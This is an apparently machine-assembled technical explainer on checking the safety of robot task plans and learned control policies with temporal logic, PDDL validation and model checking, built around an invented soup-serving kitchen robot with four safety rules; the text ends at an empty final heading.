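# Verifying the Safety of Robot Task Plans and Learned Control Policies

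## Task plans, control policies and what counts as evidence of safety

A robot driven by AI often decides what to do in two stages. First, a planner, such as a search algorithm or a language model, produces a task plan, which is a sequence of named steps like "pick up pot, light stove". Then a policy, a learned function that maps sensor readings to motor commands many times a second, turns each step into movement. Engineers can check either stage for safety. A program can search every behaviour that a task plan allows, but only as a sequence of symbols that leaves out arms, weights and distances. Checking the policy does take movement into account, but this means the check can rarely cover every case.

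Verifying a task plan differs from verifying a learned control policy largely in the number of possible cases. *SLoSa* (2026), which trains small language models to plan robot tasks, defines a planning problem by a set of symbolic states, a set of actions, an initial state, a goal and a set of safety constraints. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and effects, which hold once it ends. The checker uses these definitions to step through the plan, then evaluates the constraints over the resulting states. If ten predicates (yes-or-no statements such as "the stove is on") describe a kitchen, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and a laptop can go through them all almost instantly. A policy has far more possible inputs. One colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values.

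Instead of listing those images one by one, some methods push whole sets of inputs through a network at once. But Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that deciding whether a network ever gives a forbidden output for any input in a given set is NP-hard, and that the worst-case effort grows exponentially with the size of the network. Even a complete answer covers only a single decision. Each action changes what the sensors will read next, so a policy that passes the check at every step can still lead to an accident over many steps.

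A symbolic plan can also leave out details that matter for safety. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with the one-step plan "go to the hall" and a rule against entering a construction area. The checker accepts the plan because it contains no step that enters the area, but the robot's route to the hall runs through it. The same thing happened in all twelve of the paper's test cases built around this pattern. The difference between what a plan step states and everything the robot may do while carrying it out is called the abstraction gap.

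### A kitchen robot with four rules

In this invented example, a robot has one arm and a wheeled base. Its owner, sitting in the living room, asks it to heat the soup and bring it over. The robot can get there from the kitchen through a freshly mopped hallway or a dry dining room. The planner returns eight steps: pick up pot, place pot on stove, light stove, wait six minutes, turn off stove, pour soup into bowl, carry bowl to living room, set bowl on side table. The robot must follow four rules.

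- R1: The stove is off before the robot leaves the kitchen, and within ten minutes of lighting.
- R2: The robot never enters the wet hallway.
- R3: The gripper stays at least 0.30 m from any person.
- R4: The robot does not spill the soup.

The owner's request contains nothing harmful, so a filter on its wording would let it pass. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms* that text guardrails do not verify whether an action respects the limits of the robot's body and surroundings, and that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. The rules therefore have to apply to the plan and the movement themselves. Before a program can check either one against a rule, somebody must write the rule as a specification in a formal language, usually a temporal logic, which has operators for order and time.

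### From the instruction to the motors

The robot receives the instruction once, and the task it starts lasts minutes. The planner breaks this task into steps. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI-driven robots, represents each step as an intermediate goal, the skill that should reach it, and the arguments of that skill. A skill is a policy or controller that carries out one step, typically over several seconds. For the seventh step of the soup plan, the goal is "bowl in living room", the skill is "carry", and the arguments are the bowl and the destination.

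Some planners run once before the robot moves and again only if something fails, while others keep running as it moves. The planner in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) is a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and produces text. It runs in the background about twice a second and writes the current subtask to a buffer, where the policy reads it.

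The policy takes recent observations and the current subtask and returns a block of future actions, called an action chunk. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language-action models (VLAs, large neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot actions), reports the timing for one VLA, OpenVLA-OFT. The robot executes an action every 50 milliseconds, but the network runs only once per eight actions, or every 400 milliseconds. Between runs, the policy gets no new camera image. This is a concern for R3 because a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s covers 0.20 m in that time, two thirds of the distance it has to keep, before the policy can respond to a person who has leaned in.

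A faster controller usually sits below the policy and drives the motors. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement by the robot maker Figure, describes a humanoid robot with three layers of control. The slowest, System 2, interprets scenes and language and puts behaviours in order. System 1 sends joint targets 200 times a second, and System 0 turns them into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced. In the company's demonstration, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 actions. Each action, which would be one line in a task plan, therefore takes about four seconds on average and involves roughly 800 joint targets and 4,000 rounds of motor commands.

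### When there is no plan to check

Helix 02 has no such line that a checker could read. System 2 passes its goals to System 1 as latents, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the networks learned in training. The first Helix worked similarly. According to *Leap-VLA* (2026), it had a 7-billion-parameter VLM running at 7 to 9 Hz, connected by a single fixed-size vector to an 80-million-parameter policy running at 200 Hz.

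A design can also drop the division altogether, so that one VLA takes the owner's request and produces arm movements until the soup is on the table. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* allows for a single model that may absorb parts of perception, reasoning and action, while memory, monitoring and safety checks stay outside it. Without a task plan, the assessor loses a valuable check, because a program can no longer establish before anything moves that "turn off stove" comes before "carry bowl". R1 then has to be checked from the robot's movement. The assessor can run the robot many times and count how often it meets R1, or watch the stove during the run and step in.

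Some robots fall between the two extremes because their steps are readable but arrive one at a time. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) reduces many of these systems to a common loop. A VLM picks an instruction, a VLA carries it out until a success detector or a fixed timer ends the step, and the VLM picks the next one. A checker can read every instruction, but it has to approve "light stove" before "turn off stove" has been generated, with no assurance that it will be.

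A readable plan may also have little influence on what the robot does. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a system adapted from π0.5, a VLA by the company Physical Intelligence, in which the planner writes out waypoints for the movement. They found that the part of the network that generates actions underused those waypoints, and they had to change its structure and training to give the plan more weight. This one system may not be typical, but the result seems a good reason to measure how closely a policy follows its plan before relying on a finding that the plan is safe.

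### Verification, testing and run-time protection

Verification, in the strict sense, means proving that a system meets its specification in every behaviour that a model of it allows. Model checking is the classic method. A program explores all possible executions of a discrete model and either confirms the specification or returns a counterexample, a concrete sequence that breaks it (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, 2026). Suppose the planner adds a branch to the soup plan so that, if there is no clean bowl, the robot fetches one from the dining room while the soup heats. The program would then return a short counterexample to R1 in which the robot lights the stove, finds no bowl, and leaves the kitchen.

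Testing means running the system, in simulation or on hardware, and observing its behavior. One complete run of a policy on a task is called a rollout. Testers can choose rollouts at random or use falsification, in which a program searches for conditions that make the system violate its specification. Any violation it finds is immediately useful because an engineer can replay it. If the search finds none, the result is much harder to interpret, and Manganaris and colleagues state that it does not guarantee correctness.

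Run-time protection acts while the robot works. A monitor, typically a small state machine, follows events and reports when a specification is broken. A safety filter changes or blocks a policy's commands when they would take the robot out of a safe set of states. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* lists four ways such protection can fail: an incomplete specification, an outdated estimate of the state, an inaccurate model of the dynamics, and a situation in which no safe action remains. For example, once a full bowl of soup has tipped far enough, no motor command can stop the spill, and a monitor for R4 can only report it.

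### Formal, statistical and empirical evidence

The same kind of check can give strong or weak evidence of safety. A safety filter, for example, may rest on a proof or only on a good record in trials. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, sorts safety claims by the strongest support that each work gives for them. Formal evidence is a proof within an explicit model and set of constraints. Statistical evidence is a probability statement about failure, such as a bound, under stated assumptions. Empirical evidence consists of results observed in simulations, benchmarks or case studies, without a proof or a bound.

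Formal evidence does not show that the model fits the world. A proof that the soup plan obeys R1 assumes that the action "turn off stove" has the effect "stove off". If the knob slips in the gripper, the burner stays on even though the proof is correct.

The same trials can provide both empirical and statistical evidence. If the robot carries a bowl of soup 300 times and never spills, the count alone is empirical evidence. It also supports a statistical claim if we assume that the runs are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as later use. If the true rate of spills were p, the chance of 300 clean runs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. The assessor can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the robot spills at most about once in a hundred runs. This bound is fairly weak, because at three bowls a day it allows roughly one spill a month.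 It also does not identify which runs will go wrong, and it no longer applies if conditions change, for example if the owner buys shallower bowls.

Without the assumption about conditions, the 300 runs support only a claim about the conditions in which they were run. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* notes that trials without an accident cannot establish zero risk. But empirical evidence is often the best available. Kim and colleagues find formal support weak for long tasks with a lot of physical contact, and pouring soup from a pot held by a gripper is that kind of task. They also warn against counting general robustness as safety evidence. A policy that still delivers the soup in dim light is robust, but this is evidence about R3 only if somebody measured how close the gripper came to the owner.

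### Plan checks and policy checks compared

Evidence that a task plan is safe does not show that the control policy is safe, or vice versa. Kim and colleagues write that "a formally verified plan does not imply safe contact". The table shows what each kind of check applies to and what it can establish.

| | Plan check | Policy check |
|---|---|---|
| Object checked | The named steps of the task plan, with any branches and routes that the model includes | The policy's outputs for a set of inputs, or the movement of policy and robot together |
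| Model needed | A finite set of states, with preconditions and effects for every action | For a proof, the network itself and, beyond a single decision, the dynamics of robot and surroundings; for trials, a simulator or the real robot |
| Rules expressible | Order of steps, forbidden places and states, deadlines if the steps have durations | Distance, speed, force and tilt at each moment, and their course over time |
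| Moment of checking | Before the robot moves, and again whenever the plan changes | Before release for proofs and trials; during the run for filters and monitors |
| Strongest claim available | Formal: no behaviour of the model breaks the rule | Formal for a small network or for a filter around a policy, given a model of the dynamics; for a large VLA by itself, usually statistical |

The methods in the right-hand column differ widely in how many movements a single verdict covers. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robot policies, ranks the physical ones on this basis. An invariance certificate is a proof, from the equations of motion, that the robot can stay inside a safe set, and it covers every trajectory those equations can produce. A reachability check computes all the states the robot could reach while following one planned movement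 or a family of them, and its verdict covers only those movements.

Across the whole collection, Wan and colleagues find that the less effort a verdict takes, and the earlier and more often it is given, the less it tends to reveal about the task. Formal rules are easy to apply, but only once the necessary information about the state is available, and getting that information can be most of the work. For the kitchen robot, the work differs by rule. Checking R2 requires a map of the routes and a short search. Checking R3 requires a model of how the arm moves and a reliable estimate of where the owner is, updated many times a second. Checking R4 may well require several hundred trials with bowls of soup.

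## Writing the safety rules and assigning each to a level

Engineers usually derive safety rules from a list of hazards. One influential method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), works backward from harm. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), the analyst lists the losses to prevent, such as a house fire, then the hazards that can lead to them, and turns each hazard into a constraint that rules it out. For the soup robot, "a burner is lit and nobody is watching it" becomes "the stove is off before the robot leaves the kitchen". *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) includes a step between hazard and constraint, in which the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, or commands that lead to the hazard. The robot could leave the kitchen too early, or it could stay and turn the knob too late, so R1 has two halves.

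The engineer then writes each constraint as a formula, lists the measurements needed to check whether the formula is true, and assigns the constraint to a level where those measurements are available. That level may be the task plan, the robot's movement, or trials with real soup.

### Rules about states and order

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines predicates such as `stove_on` into formulas about a trace, which is a sequence of states. Besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→), it has four operators for time, which Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define as follows:

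- `X p` (next): p holds in the next state.
- `F p` (eventually): p holds now or in some later state.
- `G p` (always): p holds now and in every later state.
- `p U q` (until): q holds now or in some later state, and p holds in every state before that.

The soup plan produces nine states, one at the start and one after each step. The first half of R1 becomes `G (stove_on → in_kitchen)`. An "if … then" formula is true whenever its first part is false, so the only states to check are the two where the stove is on, which follow "light stove" and "wait six minutes". The robot is in the kitchen in both, so the plan satisfies the formula.

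This formula would also accept a robot that stands beside a lit stove forever. Adding `F ¬stove_on` to the "then" part would require the stove to be off at some point, but standard LTL describes infinite traces, where there is always more time for that to happen. No finite run can violate such a requirement, which Manganaris and colleagues class as a guarantee. A safety formula can be violated within a finite run, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) gives the example of an underwater robot that must always leave a coral reef within one step, `G (coral → X ¬coral)`. Two consecutive states in the reef violate this rule.

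Since robot tasks end, many projects use LTLf, a finite-trace version of LTL that treats the last state as the end of time. Under LTLf, a plan that finishes with the stove on fails `F ¬stove_on`.

The rules also differ in how much history a checker must store. An invariant is a condition that every state must meet on its own, like R2, `G ¬in_wet_hallway`. An ordering rule depends on what has already happened. For example, if the robot must turn off the stove before pouring, the formula is `¬pour U turn_off`, and the checker must record whether the stove has been turned off. The first half of R1 is an invariant if the checker receives the state of the burner, and an ordering rule if it receives only the robot's actions. This difference matters when choosing a test set, because *MANIGUARD* (2026) notes that several recent safety test sets for robot arms rely mainly on checks of single states,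 which gives them limited support for ordering rules.

### Rules about distance and time

Signal temporal logic (STL) can express timed rules and the distance limit in R3. It replaces yes-or-no predicates with real-valued measurements compared against a threshold, and it attaches time intervals to the operators. With time in seconds, the second half of R1 is `G (stove_on → F[0,600] ¬stove_on)`. If d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the nearest person, R3 is `G (d − 0.30 ≥ 0)`.

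An STL formula also has a robustness value, which measures by how much a run satisfies or breaks it. For a threshold, the value is the margin. For "always", it is the smallest margin over time, and for "eventually", the largest.

Suppose a tracker measures d every 0.4 seconds while the robot sets down the bowl, and returns 0.70, 0.55, 0.41, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.52 m. The margins are 0.40, 0.25, 0.11, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.22 m. The robustness of R3 is the smallest of these, 0.04 m, which is positive, so the robot obeyed the rule. If the fourth distance had been 0.27 m, the robustness would have been −0.03 m and the robot would have violated the rule.

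The result holds only for the moments when the tracker took a measurement. If d can change at 0.5 m/s, it could fall from 0.34 to 0.26 m and rise again to 0.38 m between two measurements. The robot would then have broken R3 even though the recorded robustness value was positive.

### Which level can decide each rule

| Rule | Formula | Class | Measurements needed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, leaving | `G (stove_on → in_kitchen)` | Invariant | State of the burner, robot's room | Task plan, then a monitor |
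| R1, ten minutes | `G (stove_on → F[0,600] ¬stove_on)` | Timed | State of the burner, a clock | Monitor; task plan only if steps have maximum durations |
| R2 | `G ¬in_wet_hallway` | Invariant | Route, then position on a map | Planned route, then a monitor |
| R3 | `G (d − 0.30 ≥ 0)` | Invariant on a real-valued signal | Distance, many times a second | Movement: proof or safety filter |
| R4 | `G ¬spilled` | Invariant | Soup outside the bowl | Trials |

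The soup plan does not contain enough information to check the ten-minute part of R1. After "wait six minutes", four minutes remain for turning the knob, and the plan does not give a duration for that step. LTL cannot express durations in minutes, so an engineer who uses it must supply a predicate that becomes true when a timer runs out. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) do this in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* for a mine rover that has to leave a blast zone within 30, 60 or 120 seconds. If "turn off stove" had a maximum duration of one minute, the soup robot's total would be about seven minutes and the plan would pass. Someone would then have to verify that the skill finishes within a minute even when the gripper slips.

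R2 depends on the robot's route, which the plan leaves out, so `in_wet_hallway` is false in all nine states whichever way the robot drives. Either the planner has to list the rooms along the route, or a second program has to check the path that the navigation software proposes.

R3 has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The plan has one state before "set bowl on side table" and one after it, but the gripper comes closest to the owner between the two, so checking R3 requires measuring the distance between them continuously.

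R4 has the shortest formula but is the hardest rule to verify. A proof would need a model that predicts when soup spills from a bowl, given the soup's thickness, the fill level, the grip and every jolt of the base, and no tractable model of this exists. An engineer could replace R4 with a limit on tilt, which is easy to check, but a level bowl also spills if the base brakes hard. R4 therefore has to be tested in trials.

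Rules can also conflict. If the owner leans in suddenly, the gripper may have to pull back so fast that the soup spills. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), a paper on caregiving robots, separates hard constraints from soft ones, which the robot may relax to stay safe. Here R3 should probably be hard and R4 soft.

### How well language models translate rules

An engineer can write four formulas by hand, but automatic translation becomes important when users add rules in their own words, such as "stay away from the cat's bowl". Large language models are now good at this when the vocabulary is fixed and the rules are simple. Schön and colleagues tested models on 599 commands for their mine rover, with 36 predicates and eleven families of rules. Claude Opus 5.5 produced a formula equivalent to the intended one for 97.2% of the commands, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 96.2%. On 678 instructions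 with open-ended place and object names, the two models reached 91.0% and 88.5%. On 1,992 sentences with deeply nested conditions, they fell to 74.0% and 73.3%. Small models that fit on a robot did much worse without extra training, and none of the twenty that the team prompted exceeded 57.5% on any of the three sets.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a rule hard to translate into linear temporal logic (LTL) in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They paired 1,475 formulas, many of them randomly generated, with 5,900 English sentences. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 69% correctly. Accuracy fell as formulas grew larger and nested more temporal operators, while sentence length mattered less. When they replaced the abstract predicates with coloured regions that a robot had to visit or avoid, the same model's accuracy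 dropped to 48.4%.

Part of that drop comes from grounding, which means matching words to the predicates a particular robot has. *GinSign* (2025) measured its effect separately for two earlier translators. They got the logical structure right in 95 to 100% of cases, but only 39 to 74% of their formulas were correct once every predicate also had to match the real system. Giving the model a fixed list of predicates therefore seems sensible.

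STL is harder because the numbers have to be right too. In *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), people judged translations of 100 English requirements, and Claude Opus 4.7 and the team's own small model each got 53% right. Newer models may do better. *ReasonSTL* also classifies 75 wrong answers by GPT-5.4. In 40% of them, the model had added a temporal operator that the requirement didn't call for, typically by reading "surges past 75 amperes" as the moment of crossing when the rule applied to any current above 75. About 35% contained a wrong number or unit, and about 35% an ambiguous signal name. Adding an operator in this way would be dangerous for R3, because a formula triggered only when the gripper crosses the 0.30 m line would miss a run that begins with the gripper already 0.20 m from the owner.

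### Valid formulas that state the wrong rule

Few of these errors are in syntax. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricted a small model, Mistral-7B, to grammatical output and gave it relevant examples. The share of valid formulas rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, but only 38.5% had the right meaning. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, checked 450 formulas from six models by hand and found two syntax errors. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 23 it could be true even when the system broke the rule.

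One of their requirements allowed manual override except under two conditions. The models often wrote that override is permitted if neither condition holds, which doesn't forbid override when one of them does. Only 17% of attempts at this requirement succeeded. The same mistake in R1 would give `G (¬stove_on → may_leave)`, which stays true even if the robot leaves while the stove is on.

Translating instructions into temporal logic can also lose the order of the steps. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) translates "Heat water, add tea, serve" as `F heat_water ∧ F add_tea ∧ F serve`, which a robot could satisfy by serving first. The system uses Spot, a temporal logic library, only to check the syntax of formulas.

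Spot can also check whether two formulas are equivalent, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both. Suppose one model translates the first half of R1 as `G (stove_on → in_kitchen)` and another as `in_kitchen U turn_off`. An equivalence check would show that they differ. For example, if the robot turns off the stove, lights it again to reheat the soup, and leaves while it is still on, the run violates the first formula but satisfies the second, which stops applying after the first turn-off. The second formula also wrongly rejects a run in which the robot serves the soup cold and never uses the stove.

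This method needs a second formula, and both may contain the same mistake. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls the problem circular because proving that a specification has the right meaning requires another specification that is already correct.

Example traces partly avoid this, because people find it easier to judge a concrete run than a formula. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies runs that should pass and runs that should fail with each test sentence. The choice of runs matters because a faulty formula can still classify some of them correctly. The faulty `in_kitchen U turn_off` correctly accepts the original soup plan and rejects the version in which the robot fetches a bowl while the soup heats. Its error shows up only in the reheating and cold-soup runs.

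Human review is still necessary. Bayat and colleagues use fixed grammatical rules to translate each formula back into English, and the user must confirm the translation before the system builds a controller. This check should catch a missing condition, but "the robot is in the kitchen until it turns off the stove" sounds right to almost anyone, so the reviewer should see the example runs as well. Reviewers also need to check the numbers. Ye and colleagues found a reference formula in their own benchmark in which a radius of 5 cm had become limits of 5 mm on each axis.

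Sometimes the English sentence has two meanings. "Wait until the hallway is dry, then reach the living room within two minutes" does not make clear when the two minutes begin. A translator should return both readings and let the user choose. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tested ChatGPT on five ambiguous sentences, and 11 of the 14 formulas it returned matched a legitimate reading. Most of its mistakes were about when a condition applies.

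### Hazards without a rule

A proof that the robot obeys R1 to R4 does not cover hazards that nobody wrote down. The four rules would let the robot serve soup hot enough to scald, leave a tea towel against the burner, or carry a full bowl over the owner's laptop. *Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (2025) criticises LTL-based methods for needing people to list every unsafe condition in advance.

Language models can help with the list. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report that models completed parts of a hazard analysis with high accuracy when tested on real analyses written by engineers and researchers. But agreement with existing analyses is weak evidence that a model would find hazards that people missed. Such tools also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to them and finds,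 for example, that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description.

Standards and laws are a second source of rules. Obi and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, draw on ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, to decide which properties of a command to check. For automated cars, *SanDRA* (2025) writes German traffic rules in LTLf.

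A standard can also show that a threshold is wrong. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to derive a minimum-distance rule from ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, subject to verification by engineers. The distance must be at least the maximum relative speed times the reaction time, plus 1.5 times the braking distance. If the gripper moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.4 s and brakes within 0.05 m, the required distance is 0.275 m, and the 0.30 m in R3 is just enough. If the owner also leans in at 0.5 m/s, the required distance rises to 0.475 m, and R3 would be too weak even if the robot always obeyed it.

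Other projects base their safety rules on the objects in the scene. *SENTINEL* (2025) has a language model translate written safety requirements into LTL, using a list of the objects and their possible states. In *SafeManip* (2026), an object's properties determine which LTLf templates apply. Templates need the same scrutiny as other formulas. If a template required only that a dangerous appliance be off eventually, a stove could burn for three hours before being turned off and still satisfy it.

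*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) has a language model write rules from general safety principles and the objects present, without showing it the user's instruction, so the wording of a request cannot influence the rules. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) uses a vision-language model to examine the scene and the task, and can return a rule against moving a cup above a laptop. But it works from a single image taken at the start, so it would miss a laptop that the owner opens while the soup is heating.

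## Checking a task plan against the rules

To check a task plan, a program needs the rules as formulas and a model of what each step requires and changes. Engineers often write this model in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which dates from 1998. A PDDL model has two parts. The domain lists the predicates and actions, and the problem lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In the soup robot's domain, "light stove" could look like this:

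```
(:action light-stove
  :precondition (and (in-kitchen) (not (holding-pot)) (not (stove-on)))
  :effect (stove-on))
```

The robot has only one arm, so it has to put the pot down before it can turn the knob. When the checker reaches this action in a plan, it tests the three preconditions, sets `stove-on` to true, and leaves every other predicate unchanged.

PDDL normally treats any fact missing from the initial state as false. If the camera misses a tea towel on the burner, the checker treats the towel as absent. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, consider this assumption unsuitable for robots that perceive only part of a room. Their household checker can return "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown", and when the result is "unknown", it asks the user for the missing fact.

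### What the validator VAL checks

The standard checker for PDDL plans is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), first developed for a planning competition with several thousand plans to check. VAL starts from the initial state and goes through the plan one action at a time, testing each action's preconditions and then applying its effects. It then checks whether the final state meets the goal. According to *SCOPE* (2026), a validator of this kind also confirms that every object in the plan exists and has the right type. If the plan fails, the validator reports the failing action and the missing predicates.

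*PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) extends the language to actions with durations, and VAL can check these plans too. Suppose an engineer models heating the soup as a six-minute action that requires the robot to be in the kitchen throughout. If the planner schedules a trip to the dining room in the second minute, VAL rejects the plan, because it checks the requirement again after every event during the action.

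Howey and colleagues used VAL for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charge changes continuously. Testing such a quantity only at the start and end of an action can miss a violation in between. One of their examples is the condition t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but about −0.44 at t = 0.5. VAL therefore has to check whether the expression crosses zero between the endpoints.

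The validator may itself contain errors, and VAL is a C++ program that is hard to inspect. In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) therefore built another validator and used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that it correctly implements their definition of a valid plan. The new validator agreed with VAL on every test plan and never took more than a second. The proof does not cover the part that reads the PDDL files.

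VAL counts a plan as valid if the robot can execute it and it reaches the goal, but such a plan can still break a safety rule. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a PDDL validator with three verdicts: unsafe, safe but short of the goal, and valid. In its standard tests, "unsafe" mostly meant that an action's preconditions did not hold. VAL can enforce R1 only if someone writes the rule into the model. One way is to add `(not (stove-on))` to the preconditions of every action that takes the robot out of the kitchen, but this fails if the engineer overlooks one of those actions. PDDL3, a later version of the language, avoids this problem with an `always` constraint that applies to every state.

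### Model checking the first half of R1

VAL follows the single sequence of states that a plan produces, whereas model checking covers every sequence that a model allows. The model is a transition system, which Manganaris and colleagues define as consisting of states, actions, the transitions that each action makes possible, the initial states, and a label for each state that lists the predicates true in it.

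A small model is enough to check the first half of R1, `G (stove_on → in_kitchen)`. The robot is in the kitchen, the dining room or the living room, the stove is on or off, and the robot is holding the pot or not. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 world states. The robot can go from any room to any other. In the kitchen it can also pick up or put down the pot and, if its gripper is empty, turn the stove on or off. These actions produce 30 transitions.

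Next, the program turns the rule into a monitor with two states, "obeyed" and "broken". The monitor starts in "obeyed" and reads the label of each world state the robot reaches. If the stove is on and the robot is outside the kitchen, the monitor switches to "broken" and stays there.

The program then combines the two into a product. Each product state pairs a world state with a monitor state, so there are at most 12 × 2 = 24. Only 20 of them can occur, because the monitor can't be in "obeyed" while the stove is on and the robot is in one of the other two rooms.

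Finally, the program searches the product for a state in which the monitor reads "broken". If it tries all sequences of one action before any sequence of two, it finds a shortest violation:

| Action | Robot | Stove | Pot | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Kitchen | Off | Not held | Obeyed |
| Light stove | Kitchen | On | Not held | Obeyed |
| Go to dining room | Dining room | On | Not held | Broken |

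This counterexample shows that the robot's skills can break R1 when used in an arbitrary order, so the robot's safety depends on the plan. The soup plan itself may still be safe.

A rule such as "the stove is eventually off" needs more than a two-state monitor, because no finite run can violate it. For these rules, the program translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that accepts an infinite sequence if it passes through certain states infinitely often. A violation is then a lasso, a finite path that leads into a loop. For example, the robot might light the stove and then pick up and put down the pot forever. The model checker SPIN works this way, as *Reverse Engineering of Middleware for Verification of Robot Control Architectures* (2014) explains, and it also covers every order in which the steps of parallel processes can interleave.

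### Checking one plan, checking every outcome and building a strategy

A fixed plan removes most of the search. The soup plan specifies the next action at every point, so the program only has to examine the plan's nine states. The monitor reads "obeyed" in all of them.

This result depends on every action having exactly one effect. If the knob may slip, the model has to include two possible outcomes for "turn off stove", and the same plan fails. In the counterexample, the knob slips and the robot carries the soup to the living room with the burner still lit. An engineer could repair the plan by having the robot look at the burner after each attempt and turn the knob again if the burner is still lit. Assuming the robot always sees the burner correctly, the repaired plan no longer fails this way, however often the knob slips. But it no longer satisfies the ten-minute half of R1, because nothing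 limits the number of attempts.

A plan with ten steps and two possible outcomes per step has 1,024 possible runs. Many of these runs lead to the same states, and the program searches each state only once, so checking every outcome takes less work than checking each run separately.

Synthesis starts without a plan and constructs a strategy from the model that satisfies the formula, so the result is correct by construction. Tumova and colleagues describe the standard method for models without uncertainty. The program builds a product as before, but now looks for a path that satisfies the formula and reads the robot's actions from that path. If no such path exists, no sequence of actions in the model can satisfy the formula.

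When actions have uncertain effects, synthesis becomes a game in which the robot chooses the actions and an opponent chooses the outcomes. Suppose the soup robot must obey R1 and eventually deliver hot soup. An opponent who makes the knob slip every time can keep the robot in the kitchen forever, so no strategy guarantees that it does both. The engineer could add a skill, such as closing the gas valve, or assume that the knob will eventually turn if the robot keeps trying.

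GR(1), a restricted part of LTL, is designed for such assumptions. Its formulas have the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, the robot meets its goals", and synthesis for them takes much less computation than for full LTL. But such a formula is also true whenever an assumption is false. If the engineer places R1 among the goals and the knob jams permanently, a strategy that leaves the stove on still counts as correct. R1 should therefore hold even when the assumption fails.

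### Actions that fail with a known probability

An exhaustive check gives the same result whether the knob slips once in ten attempts or once in a million. Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each outcome and calculates how likely the robot is to break the rule. PRISM and Storm are two widely used tools for this. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), for instance, uses PRISM, which returns the probability that a property holds instead of a yes or no.

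Suppose the knob slips in 10% of attempts, and the camera mistakes a lit burner for one that is off in 2% of looks but never makes the opposite mistake. The robot leaves as soon as the burner appears to be off. Let x be the probability that it leaves with the stove on. This happens if the knob slips and the camera misses it, or if the knob slips, the camera notices, and a later attempt ends badly:

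x = 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.98x), so x = 0.002 / 0.902 ≈ 0.0022.

At three bowls of soup a day, the robot would break R1 about 2.4 times a year.

This model is a Markov chain, in which chance alone determines what happens next. A Markov decision process (MDP) also includes the robot's choices. The checker can calculate the lowest and highest probability over all strategies, or test a threshold such as "success has a probability of at least 0.9", as *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) describes. If the soup robot can look at the burner once or twice before leaving, the highest probability of a violation is the 0.22% above. The lowest, from always looking twice, is about 0.0044%, or roughly one violation in twenty years.

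The second figure is probably too optimistic. It holds only if the two looks fail independently, but a reflection that hides the flame once is likely to hide it again. The slip rate is also an estimate. If it is between 5% and 20%, the probability of a violation with one look ranges from about 0.1% to 0.5%. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) notes that some newer models represent this kind of uncertainty explicitly.

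The element of chance can also come from a person. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016) models a domestic robot and a person whose behaviour is partly random, and calculates the robot's highest achievable probability of success. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also describe office and care-home robots whose control software repeats such calculations as the map of the building changes.

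### What a passed check guarantees

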